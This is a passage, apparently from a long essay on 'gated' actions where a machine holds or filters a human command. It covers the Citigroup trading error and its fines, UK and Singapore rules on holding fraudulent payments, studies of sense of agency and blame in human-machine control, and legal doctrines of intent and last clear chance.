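| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

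The table shows why accounts of the case use two different figures. The order system let $196 billion through, but the trading system then rejected seven orders because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday, which left $189 billion for the algorithm. In its summary of the case, the FCA describes $255 billion as blocked, which combines the $248 billion stopped by the order system with the $7 billion rejected by the trading system.

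The algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day in proportion to the usual trading volume. This slow release limited the damage because most of the basket was still unsold when somebody noticed, whereas the wait on the crane let a worker walk under the load.

The trader noticed the problem before any of the teams monitoring the orders did. The team that normally watched such orders had handed over to another desk at 08:48 because of staff leave. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders but was busy answering clients who wanted to know why the market was falling. A third team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts about suspended orders, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the orders had been cancelled. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk screen, expecting to be more than $1 billion ahead in shares, and saw a shortfall of $800 million that was growing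 quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders, and the last sales stopped at 09:10:30.

An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The British regulators focused on the bank's controls, although trading firms sometimes dispute whether a mistaken computer trade binds them, as in Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2*.

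### Why the regulators fined the bank for its gate

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in all. Both figures include a 30 per cent discount for settling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) calls the trader's mistake the immediate cause of the error. But the rules both regulators were enforcing require a firm to have systems that prevent erroneous orders. Those systems are meant to catch mistakes such as typing a number into the wrong box, so a trader making one does not excuse the bank for lacking the control.

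The bank also knew how to build the control. Its New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft block, at $100 million. If London had had New York's block, none of the $444 billion would have reached the trading system. The FCA based its fine on this gap rather than on the $48 million loss. The starting figure was 15 per cent of the £480.8 million in revenue from the desks that used the order system from May 2013 onwards. The FCA then reduced it for the bank's repairs and cooperation, for other regulatory action, and for the settlement.

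Other thresholds were out of date. One control suspended sales of a share after its price moved by a set percentage. The bank raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the error. There was a good reason for the change, but the setting stayed in place after that reason no longer applied, much like a stale permission.

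The PRA had been criticising the bank's controls since 2018. In August 2020, the bank's internal auditors warned that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. That November, a trader on a similar desk closed a pop-up that turned out to be important, explaining that traders saw it often. Within three days of the error, the bank cut its hard limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and within eleven days it added the missing basket limit.

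It is still hard to call the trader blameless. The 711 warnings were a poor test of anyone's attention, and people who dismiss useless warnings every day will eventually dismiss a useful one. But the one number that mattered in the last box was absurd. The fines do not settle how much the trader was at fault, since the firm and the trader can both have duties. The $255 billion that the bank blocked also does not settle who caused the sale of the rest.

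An override is limited evidence too. A trader who reads a warning and goes ahead has made a second decision with more information than the first, while one who clicks past 693 unseen lines has only repeated the first decision. A bank that wants to rely on an override as evidence that someone accepted a risk has to design the screen so that overriding requires knowing what the risk is.

Hard blocks don't fully solve the problem either. A $4 billion limit would let through a basket nearly 70 times larger than the trader intended, but a much lower limit would block large trades that clients had ordered. For orders between $100 million and $4 billion, the bank still depends on a person reading a warning.

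### Holding a payment that looks like fraud

A bank customer may order a payment because a criminal has deceived her, perhaps by posing as her solicitor or her bank. She gave the order herself and will probably confirm it if asked. Checking her identity therefore won't reveal the fraud, and the bank has to judge whether her reasons for paying are based on a lie.

Before 30 October 2024, UK banks had to carry out an ordinary payment order by the end of the next business day. Since then, the law has let a bank hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds by the end of the next business day to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and it may use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police. If an order arrives on a Monday, the bank must have grounds for suspicion by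 the end of Tuesday and must finish the hold by the end of Friday.

The bank normally has to tell the customer about the hold, give its reasons and say what it needs from her. It must also cover any interest or charges that the delay causes her. This gives her some protection against a wrongful hold, but interest and charges would not make up for losing a house because the deposit came late.

The four-day limit on holding a payment keeps the customer from waiting indefinitely, unlike the crane's expiry, which protects people from an old command. When the four days end, the bank must decide whether to make the payment, and if it has no good ground for refusing, the payment goes through.

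### Who bears the loss when the bank lets it through

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a woman had sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates after a fraudster deceived her and her husband. The UK Supreme Court held that, at common law, a bank has no general duty to protect customers from their own valid instructions, and that its basic duty is to carry them out promptly.

A regulatory scheme that began on 7 October 2024 has since reversed that result for many payments. It covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities who were tricked into sending money between UK accounts, whether by the usual fast bank transfer or by the system for large sums. The regulator capped refunds at £85,000 per claim. The bank must normally refund the customer within five business days, but it can pause that period to gather information and take up to 35. Customers have 13 months from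 the last payment to claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100.

The sending bank then recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. On a £20,000 fraud, the customer would get back at least £19,900, and each bank would pay about £10,000. On a £100,000 fraud, the scheme would leave her at least £15,000 short.

The banks owe this money whether or not a hold would have exposed the fraud. They can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning about that specific payment. Ignoring a standard warning that appears on every transfer is unlikely to count as gross negligence, and the lesson from Citigroup's pop-up was similar. The negligence exception and the £100 deduction do not apply to customers whose vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves.

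Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers phishing, in which a fake website or message gets a customer to reveal her login details and a thief uses them to make a payment. Banks must impose a 12-hour cooling-off period when someone activates a new digital security token, send instant alerts, and let customers freeze their accounts at any hour. Since June 2025 they have also had to watch for accounts that are being emptied quickly. If more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 would leave the account within 24 hours in a suspected phishing case, banks must either block the payment until they reach the customer, or notify her and hold the payment for at least 24 hours.

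The bank bears the loss if it failed in a duty. If it didn't, the telecoms company bears the loss if it failed in its own duty, which is to filter out scam text messages. If both did everything required of them, the customer bears the loss.

| What happened | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| The customer ordered the payment because a fraudster deceived her | The two banks share the refund, up to the limit | Outside the framework, so the loss normally stays with her |
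| A thief used her stolen login details, and the bank neglected a duty | Her bank normally refunds her | Her bank pays |
| The same, but only the telecoms company neglected a duty | Her bank normally refunds her | The telecoms company pays |
| The same, but nobody neglected a duty | Her bank normally refunds her | The customer pays |

Only the top row is a gated action in the full sense, because in the others the thief gives the command. So the Singapore framework does least for customers who make the payment themselves. Singapore added a stronger gate for them in July 2025, when its police gained the power to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer and who will not listen to warnings. The order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can renew it. It blocks payments that the customer still wants to make and may attempt every day, and no other gate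 in finance does this for so long.

British banks must refund customers who are tricked into paying criminals. This may seem unfair, because the banks followed their instructions correctly. The best argument for the rule is that a bank sees thousands of frauds, while a customer usually sees one. The receiving bank, which opened the criminal's account, is even better placed than the customer to have noticed something. Making banks pay also gives them a reason to improve the systems that hold or block suspicious payments. However, customers who expect a refund may take less care, and the exception for gross negligence covers only the worst cases.

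The rule also gives banks a financial reason to hold payments. Suppose that a suspicious payment of £10,000 would cost the sending bank £5,000 if it were fraudulent, and that a hold costs the bank £20 in staff time and interest. The bank then saves money on average by holding any such payment with more than a 0.4 per cent chance of fraud. At that threshold, 249 of every 250 holds would delay an honest payment. The legal requirement of reasonable grounds for suspicion is supposed to prevent this. It is almost the only safeguard, because most of the cost of a wrongful hold falls on the person waiting for the money.

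## How people experience and judge responsibility for gated actions

British banks usually have to refund a defrauded customer regardless of whether she felt in control of the payment or what outsiders think of her. Few other gated actions have such a rule. An operator's feelings during a hold affect how closely she watches the load, and other people's judgments afterwards can decide who loses a job. Psychologists have measured both kinds of reaction, but rarely with delays longer than about two seconds.

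### Asking people, and timing them

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world. A common explanation is that the brain predicts each action's result and compares the prediction with what the senses detect. If they match, the person feels she caused the result. A delay weakens the feeling because the predicted result does not arrive on time.

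The simplest way to measure people's sense of control is to ask them to rate it, for instance from 1 to 9. In their review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to give each one a different rating, even if they felt equally in control in all of them. In many experiments, ratings fall steadily as the delay between an action and its effect grows, although people still clearly perceive that their action caused the effect.

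Intentional binding is a measure that doesn't require asking people about control. In the original version, a person watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. She presses a key when she likes, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. In some blocks of trials she reports where the hand was when she pressed, and in others where it was when she heard the tone. The researchers compare these reports with those from blocks in which the key makes no sound or the tone comes by itself. When her press causes the tone, she tends to place the press a little late and the tone a little early. If the two shifts were 15 and 45 milliseconds, the interval would seem to last 190 milliseconds instead of 250. The effect disappears if her movement is involuntary, so psychologists took it as a sign of agency. In a simpler version, she just estimates how long the interval lasted.

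Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that the shortening can come from a belief that one event caused the other, from the predictability of the effect, or from where people direct their attention. This is a serious problem for research on gates, because a measure that responds to causal belief could miss a felt lack of control over timing. A crane operator may be certain that her press caused the bricks to come down and still feel that she had no control over the timing. Binding and ratings also often give conflicting results. Binding is so noisy that researchers have to average over many trials, so nobody could use it to find out what an operator felt during one accident.

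### A filter that people did not notice

The experiment closest to gating used a computer game. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students tried to steer a moving dot into a square in a corner of the screen as quickly as possible. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, and holding a key down turned it faster. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, which stayed the same throughout a trial.

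In half of the 60 trials, the computer secretly filtered the commands. Whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square's direction, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away. After each trial, the students rated how much control they felt they had over the dot, from 1 to 9.

| Delay | Commands ignored in filtered trials | Felt control with the filter, compared with no filter |
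|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Higher |

At the longest delay, the students felt more in control when the computer blocked half of their commands than when it carried out all of them. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the students' success at the task, since people who reach a goal tend to infer that they were in control. At 400 and 700 milliseconds, students using the filter got the dot to the square sooner and with fewer key presses. At 100 milliseconds, they could check each press against the dot's movement, so they needed that inference less, and the filter did not make them significantly faster.

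Performing well did not cancel the effect of the delay. With the filter and a 400-millisecond delay, students did about as well as they did without the filter at 100 milliseconds, but they felt less in control. This agrees with a statistical model of the results, in which the filter raised ratings of control only by improving performance (a coefficient of 0.13, against 0.00 for any direct effect), while the delay lowered them both directly (−0.25) and by making performance worse (−0.11). The model's perfect fit to the data is weak support for it, because a model with so many links between four variables would fit almost any outcome of this experiment. The researchers also could not set how well each student performed, so they cannot be sure that good performance produced the feeling of control.

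The students did not know about the filter. Wen and colleagues had told them only that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, so they had another explanation for a key press that did nothing. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was heading for the square. With a delay of 700 milliseconds, a blocked command at first looks just like a slow one, which made the blocking hard to notice. The experiment therefore shows that people can feel in control while a machine blocks their commands, but not that they would accept the blocking if they noticed it.

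The effect does not seem to depend on secrecy, though. Wen and colleagues' 2019 review reports that another research group repeated the finding and that it held even when people knew about the assistance. But people can know about the assistance without noticing each time it acts. The review also describes a driving simulator that corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers felt less in control than when they drove manually, probably because they could easily notice the corrections.

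The filter in the dot game also had the advantage that its programmers could define a wrong command in advance, because everyone wanted the dot to reach the square. Pedal-error control in cars is similar, since few drivers want to accelerate into a wall. Most gates lack this advantage. A crane's controller has no information about why the operator wants the bricks down, and a defibrillator in sync mode may withhold the shock that the patient needs. That is unlikely to make the clinician feel more in control.

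### Taking over the decision, the press or the pace

Other experiments found that automation weakens the sense of agency. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. At the lowest level of automation, when another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the person chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel, and engaged it with a button. At the next level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also set the heading, and at the highest, it engaged the heading as well while the person watched.

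A message about whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the engagement. People estimated this interval, and after each block of nine trials they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, the interval seemed longer and the ratings fell. Within individuals, the two measures were strongly correlated (−0.84 on average), but each correlation was based on only four points.

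At the three lower levels, the person finished by pressing the same button, so her feeling of control must have depended partly on what she had done before the press. Because a gate acts after the person has given the command, Berberian and colleagues' result is a better guide to approving a machine's proposals than to gating.

Even a prompt to act may weaken a person's sense of agency. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested 180 people online in three groups. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, another pressed after an alert from the computer, and the third watched the computer act by itself. A sound followed 1.25 to 2.25 seconds later, and people then reproduced the interval. On average, the first group made it 29 milliseconds too short, the prompted group 31 milliseconds too long, and the watching group 84 milliseconds too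 long. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations of the answers, which were around 400 milliseconds. In the prompted group, the error was about 2 milliseconds when people had to remember two letters at the same time, but 61 when they had to remember eight. If longer estimates reflect a weaker sense of agency, a busy operator who presses because a light came on may feel less involved than one with nothing else to think about.

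Control over pace is closer to what a gate takes away. In *Effects of Timing on Users’ Agency during Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Yu and Blackwell ran two experiments with the same 22 people. In the first, people had to remember which shapes appeared, one after another, at which of four places on a screen. Sometimes they set the pace by clicking for each shape. Sometimes they clicked through four crosses and the computer then copied their rhythm. In the other versions, the computer set its own regular or irregular pace. People felt most in control of the pace when they set all of it, less when the computer copied their rhythm, less again when it used its own regular rhythm, and least when its rhythm was irregular.

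Their ratings partly reflected the facts, since they did control the pace in the version they rated highest. More surprisingly, people felt they had made the least effort when they set the pace, even though this took more clicking and they found it the most physically demanding version. They also remembered the shapes better than with the irregular rhythm.

The second experiment used beeps and a clock hand. By the timing measure, people's sense of agency was highest when they triggered every beep, lower when the computer kept a regular rhythm, and lowest when it beeped irregularly. (Yu and Blackwell say the irregular beeps had the strongest binding effect, but in their calculation a stronger effect means *less* agency, the reverse of the usual wording.) The two measures disagreed on one point. People rated their control of the pace higher when the computer continued their own rhythm than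 when it kept a steady one of its own, but the timing measure hardly differed between the two.

If this carries over to gates, a predictable wait should reduce an operator's sense of control less than an unpredictable one. A clinician whose patient has a regular heartbeat has a short, predictable wait for the shock, whereas the crane operator's wait is unpredictable and can last up to fifteen seconds. But Yu and Blackwell tested intervals of only 0.3 to 2 seconds, and they point out that there is no evidence yet that the effect holds over longer ones.

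### Why a filter can raise the sense of agency and an autopilot lower it

Wen and colleagues' students felt more in control with help from a computer, while Berberian and colleagues' participants felt less in control. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two kinds of help were different. The dot's filter left every decision to Wen's students and corrected them when they were struggling with a long delay, whereas Berberian's autopilot took over the decisions. Help seems to raise felt control when it makes people more successful at something they are still doing.

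An experiment at the Technical University of Munich fits this explanation. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) had 22 people move a handle to steer a cursor to one of three targets. The cursor followed 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. Depending on the block, a motor pushed the handle towards the correct target, towards a wrong one, or not at all. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, people rated their sense of agency at 0.76 with no push, 0.68 with a correct push and 0.56 with a wrong one. Only the difference between no push and a wrong push was statistically significant.

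Here correct help did not raise the ratings above those for unaided control, although the display was as slow as in the harder versions of the dot game. People could manage this task without help. They missed the target in only 2.7 per cent of trials, and the push did not make them faster. Since the help did not make them more successful, the explanation from the dot game would not predict a stronger feeling of control.

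The kind of help a machine gives may also affect how much control people feel. Wen and colleagues' review describes a remotely operated construction machine that blended the operator's movements with an ideal path. Operators performed better than in manual operation and felt about as much in control. When the system instead steered towards the goal, their sense of agency dropped sharply. A gate that lets the operator guide the load once it is moving might therefore feel less intrusive than one that completes the whole descent after a single press.

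Results from the timing measure still conflict. Berberian and colleagues found an effect of automation at 1,500 and 2,250 milliseconds but not at 750, while Endo and colleagues found an effect of the push at 300 and 500 milliseconds but not at 700. An interval of about 0.7 seconds was apparently too short to show the effect in Berberian's task and too long in Endo's. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the right interval depends on the task and the delays people experience in it. If so, it would be hard to predict what binding should look like for a gate, especially one that holds a command for eight seconds.

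Kong's 2026 paper helps to sort these results by distinguishing three kinds of agency that people can feel. Decision-level agency is the feeling of having formed and committed to an intention, action-level agency is the feeling of moving one's body, and outcome-level agency is the feeling of having caused an effect. Most experiments measure outcome-level agency. The crane operator decided to lower the bricks and moved her own thumb, so a hold should mainly weaken her feeling of having caused the lowering. An autopilot that proposes a heading interferes earlier, with the pilot's decision.

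The levels may be less separate than this suggests. In a conceptual paper, Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI system will weaken decision-level agency but leave outcome-based measures unchanged. In Berberian and colleagues' experiment, however, a proposed heading lengthened the perceived interval before the outcome, even when the person set and engaged the heading herself. This result fits better with another of Kong's predictions, that disturbing a decision also weakens the feeling of causing what follows.

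None of the three levels covers timing. The operator could truthfully say "I decided to lower the bricks" and "I made them come down" and still deny that she chose when. An experiment on gates would need a separate question about timing. Of the questions in these studies, Yu and Blackwell's question about pace comes closest.

### Blame when a driver and a car both make a mistake

Outsiders who judge an accident cannot observe what the operator felt. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans recruited online about crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. In the shared-control cars, a main driver drove and a backup driver could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine.

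In a *bad intervention* crash, the main driver was correctly staying on course and the backup swerved into a pedestrian in another lane. In a *missed intervention* crash, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the backup failed to swerve, so both had made a mistake. People rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The blame and causation ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

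When only the backup made a mistake, people blamed it heavily whether it was a human or a machine. In Study 2, which had 779 participants, a human backup scored 83.1 and a machine backup 78.2, while the main driver, who had done nothing wrong, scored about 20 to 25. After a missed intervention, the same study gave these averages:

| Type of car | Blame on the human | Blame on the car or its maker |
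|---|---|---|
| Human drives alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human drives, machine is the backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, human is the backup | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Fully autonomous | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Sharing control between a human and a machine reduced the blame on the machine by 27 points when the machine was the backup and by 16 when it was driving, but it hardly reduced the blame on the human.

Part of the 27-point drop may come from the machine's role, since failing to correct someone else's mistake may seem less serious than driving into a pedestrian. Study 1, with 786 participants, separates the effect of this role from the effect of having a human driver by including a car with two machine drivers. A machine backup that failed to intervene received a blame score of 68.5 when the main driver was also a machine and 53.5 when the main driver was a human, a 15-point difference for the same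 failure.

People rated humans and machines as about equally competent, so a belief that the machine was less capable does not explain why they blamed it less. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open. They found no difference in blame in Study 3, where the driver had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. People may not agree on what counts as a mistake in those cases.

The paper later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* quotes one of the researchers, Iyad Rahwan, as saying that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to let carmakers off. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports a similar tendency, which supports the pattern, though it did not repeat the car experiment. But reading a short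 story online is very different from sitting through a trial, where lawyers would argue for days about the manufacturer's choices.

The car with a human driver and a machine backup is the most like a gate, although its machine can steer as well as refuse. When that machine fails to intervene, it lets the human do something dangerous, as a gate does in a wrongful release. Based on these results, people would blame the user more than the gate for a wrongful release. If a gate wrongly refuses a sensible command, only the gate has made a mistake, so people would probably blame it or its manufacturer.

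The crane accident is harder to classify, because the operator's command was sensible when she gave it. People who think she did all she should have will see only the controller's mistake, while those who think she should have kept watching will see two mistakes. In Study 2, a machine backup scored 78.2 when it alone was at fault and 48.5 when the human was too. The errors were different, so the gap is only a rough guide, but the manufacturer clearly has a lot to gain from any suggestion that the operator looked away.

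Awad and colleagues describe a real case in which such a suggestion spread. After a driver died in a 2016 crash with Tesla's Autopilot on, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. The press focused mostly on the driver and on a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Further investigation found no evidence for it.

### The moral crumple zone

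The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused much more on their errors than on a system that had given them so little practice for this situation.

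Awad and colleagues' results support this idea only in part. People blamed the human more than the machine when both made mistakes, and they blamed the machine less because a human was there. But they did not shift that blame to the human. In Study 2, a human who drove with a machine backup scored 72.8 for blame, slightly less than one who drove alone. The total blame seems to have fallen, which is possible because people rated each driver on a separate scale.

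The bad interventions count against a broad version of the idea, because people did not blame the human in the car when the machine alone made the mistake. In the missed interventions, the human made a real mistake that she could have avoided, so blaming her was not unfair in Elish's sense. A passenger in a fully autonomous car is a better example, because people gave her a score of about 30 although she took no part in the driving. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may think she accepted some responsibility by getting in.

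A proper test would vary how much control the human had. One group of judges might read that the crane operator had eight seconds to press a cancel button, another that she had only one second, and a third that she had no button. If all three groups blamed her equally, she would be a moral crumple zone, but if blame fell along with her control, people would be judging her fairly.

Even a reassuring result would not settle the matter, because Elish is mostly concerned with inquiries, news reports and organisations, not individual judgements. In the Israeli cheese factory described earlier, the shift supervisor held a control-room operator fully responsible for trusting a sensor that was almost always right. This was one person's opinion, but a supervisor's opinion can decide what happens to an operator, even if the 779 study participants would have judged the case differently.

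### When feeling, blame and responsibility come apart

A person can feel responsible without being blamed, and can be blamed without being responsible. Her moral responsibility depends on what she knew and could control, and we can't determine it from her own feeling or from a survey. The students in Wen and colleagues' study felt more in control when they had less control over the dot. The drivers in the Delft simulator felt responsible even where the system limited what they could do.

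A gate's design can make these things differ more. The table lists the effects we might expect from the experiments, though none of the experiments tested these designs.

| Design | What the person probably feels | Whom others probably blame after an accident | What she controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden filter that improves her results | Strong control | Mostly her, if a dangerous command of hers gets through | Less than she thinks |
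| A long hold with no cancel button | Little control during the wait | Her, if she seems to have been careless | Only whether to give the command |
| A prompt to press, followed by a hold | Less involvement than if she had acted unprompted | Her, if agreeing looks like a mistake | Whether to agree, but not when it takes effect |
| A button she must keep pressing until the release | Control throughout the hold | Her, if she had time to let go | Whether to continue, within her reaction time |

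The hidden filter is probably the most misleading. If a dangerous command got through, the user would sincerely say that she had been in control, and she might not know how often the filter had blocked earlier ones. Wen and colleagues remark that automation that improves performance without the operator noticing would probably strengthen her sense of agency. Even if so, that would be a poor reason to hide the filter, because the user needs to know about it to decide how much to rely on it.

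The long hold without a cancel button has the opposite fault. The operator may correctly feel that she has lost control, while her employer and the public still see her as the person who pressed the button. A cancel button with a half-second wait would give her almost no extra control, but everyone else would have a reason to ask why she hadn't used it.

The feeling of control still matters, even though it is unreliable. In their review, Wen and colleagues argue that people watch more closely what they feel they control, and report that drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency. An operator who feels that the bricks are no longer her concern may look away during the hold, when her attention matters most.

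Designers therefore have reason to want operators both to feel in control and to know when they are not, but these aims can conflict. A display that counted refused commands, as some pain pumps record refused presses, would have shown the students that the computer was ignoring up to half of their commands. This would have helped them understand the game, though they might have enjoyed it less. For a crane or a defibrillator, an accurate display seems worth some loss of comfort, especially since the replication of the dot experiment suggests that people can know that a filter is helping them and still feel in control.

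## How the law assigns intent and liability

A criminal court would ask what the crane operator intended and when, and a civil court would ask who has to pay for the worker's injury. Neither would need to know how much control she had felt. Most of the rules for answering these questions date from a time when few machines came between a person's act and its result.

### Act and intent at the same moment

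For most serious crimes, the prosecution has to prove that a guilty act and a guilty mind existed at the same time. A man who breaks his neighbour's window by accident has not broken it intentionally, even if he is pleased about it afterwards. Courts have stretched this rule to convict defendants who would otherwise have escaped liability only because of timing.

In *Fagan v Metropolitan Commissioner* (1969), a police officer told a driver to park, and the driver stopped with a wheel on the officer's foot. The magistrates could not decide whether he had stopped there on purpose, but they agreed that he had deliberately left the wheel there. Two of the three appeal judges upheld his conviction for assault. One of them, James, treated the driver's staying in the car, with the ignition off and the wheel on the foot, as one continuing act that became criminal once the driver meant to keep the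 wheel there. Bridge dissented because he thought the driver had done nothing after the car stopped.

In *Thabo Meli and Others v The Queen* (1954), the defendants intended to kill before they committed the act that caused death. Four men planned to kill a man and make it look like an accident. They hit him on the head, thought he was dead, and rolled him over a cliff, where he died of exposure. They argued that the attack they meant to be fatal had not killed him, and that they believed he was already dead when they rolled him over the cliff. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies, upheld the murder convictions. Legum's *Brief of Thabo Meli v. R* quotes Lord Reid's view that it was "impossible to divide up what was really one transaction". Elliott (2022), in *Criminal Law*, a list of leading cases, groups *R v Church* and *R v Le Brun* with this case. Those courts used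 similar reasoning for attackers who had no plan to kill.

### A change of mind during the hold

Suppose the crane operator hates the worker and sees him standing under the swinging load. She presses "lower" to hurt him. At second three she is horrified at what she has done, but the crane has no cancel button, and the bricks injure him at second eight.

A court could convict her without stretching the rule, because the press is the guilty act and she had the guilty mind when she pressed. She does not also have to want the injury when it happens, just as a poisoner who repents after the victim has drunk the poison is still a murderer.

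The closest English case is probably *R v Susan Lesley Jakeman* (1982, via LCCSA). Jakeman checked in two suitcases of cannabis in Ghana for a journey to London. She said she then changed her mind, and she did not collect them when her flight landed in Paris instead of Rome. Officials in Paris sent the unclaimed suitcases on to London. The Court of Appeal upheld her conviction because she had the necessary intention when she did the acts that led to the import. Much like the crane's controller, the officials completed what she had started without knowing what it was.

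This seems right, though harsh on someone who truly repents. The operator chose a method she could not stop, and if she knew that, she accepted the risk of regretting it. Her remorse could still reduce her sentence, especially if she shouted a warning.

An operator who presses innocently and forms the intention later is harder to convict. Suppose the ground is clear when she presses, but at second five she sees her enemy walk under the load and decides to let it come down. If she has to keep pressing the button until the winch starts, as a clinician does with a cardioverter, her case is very like *Fagan*, because holding the button down is a continuing act, as keeping the wheel on the officer's foot was. If a single press was enough, she is no longer doing anything when she forms the intention, and Bridge's objection applies.

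*R v Miller* (1983) offers a way round that objection. A man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and did nothing about it once he knew. An operator with a cancel button would have a similar duty to use it. An operator with no button and no time to shout could do nothing to prevent the injury, and she would not be guilty of a crime just for being glad it happened.

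In *Christopher Charles Koani v The Queen* (2017), the High Court of Australia limited how far a court can go in joining an act to an intention. Koani had loaded a shotgun, pointed it at his partner and pulled back the hammer, and the gun went off and killed her. The prosecution argued that even if he had not meant to fire at that moment, careless handling of the gun and an intention to kill would together amount to murder. The judges unanimously rejected this argument, quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. According to the Queensland Judgments summary, an intention to kill cannot simply be attached to a negligent act. The same reasoning would help an operator who wishes the worker dead but leans on the button by mistake.

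### The refused command as an attempt

If the gate refuses a malicious command, nobody gets hurt, but the operator may still have committed a crime. In England and Wales, under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt if she intends to commit an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. Pressing the button easily meets the second condition, because it is the last thing she has to do.

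She could still be guilty of an attempt even though the crane had a sensor and would never have lowered the load onto anyone, because under the Act a person can attempt something impossible. In 1986, the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who thought he was dealing in illegal drugs, although his package held a harmless powder.

The operator's beliefs about the gate do matter. If she is sure the sensor works, and demonstrates it to a visitor by pressing the button with a colleague under the load, she neither intends nor attempts to injure the colleague. Because attempt requires intent, a careless operator whose command lapsed before the load settled hasn't attempted an injury either, though workplace safety law can still punish her for exposing a worker to danger.

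A hold also gives a malicious operator time to stop the crime. In England, cancelling three seconds in would probably only reduce her sentence, since the attempt was complete when she pressed. The Model Penal Code, an American template that many states have followed in part, provides a defence for someone who voluntarily and completely gives up the crime and prevents it. An operator with a cancel button could use that defence. Without one, she would have no defence even if the command expired, because she would have done nothing to prevent the crime.

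### The last clear chance

In civil cases, English and American courts once refused damages to anyone whose own carelessness had contributed to the injury. *Davies v Mann* (1842) made an exception. The owner of a donkey had tied its front feet together and left it on a public road, where the defendant's wagon came along too fast and killed it. The owner had been careless, but he won because the wagon driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. One judge remarked that otherwise a driver could justify running over a man asleep in the road. American courts called this rule "last clear chance".

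The rule would have put much of the burden on whoever runs a gate, because the gate releases the action after the person commands it. Suppose a driver signals without checking her mirror, her car waits three seconds and then moves into the path of a lorry, and she sues the manufacturer. She was careless when she signalled, but the system had the last opportunity to avoid the crash when the car moved. If the manufacturer was careless too, the rule would let her recover her full damages.

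The last chance to avoid the accident had to be a real one, so a manufacturer might reply that its machine could not detect the danger. The Privy Council rejected a similar excuse in *British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach* (1916). A tram hit a man who had carelessly ridden onto the track in a wagon. The tram driver saw the wagon in time but could not stop because the brakes were defective. The railway was held liable because it could not defend itself by saying that its own fault had removed its last chance to stop. By analogy, a manufacturer that should have fitted a sensor could not excuse itself by pointing out that the crane had none.

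The rule could also work against the user if she had a cancel button and saw the danger in time, because she then had the last chance to prevent the harm. The rule only decided whether a careless claimant could recover damages, so it doesn't settle how the operator and the manufacturer should share liability when an innocent worker sues both.

Courts now rarely need the last-clear-chance rule, because they can reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault. Britain introduced this approach by statute in 1945, and the highest courts of Florida and California adopted it in 1973 and 1975. A worker who ignored a barrier, lost £100,000 and was 20 per cent at fault would now receive £80,000, where he would once have received nothing, or the full amount if the rule applied. Four American states, including Virginia and Maryland, still generally bar careless claimants from recovering damages,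 so they need the rule.

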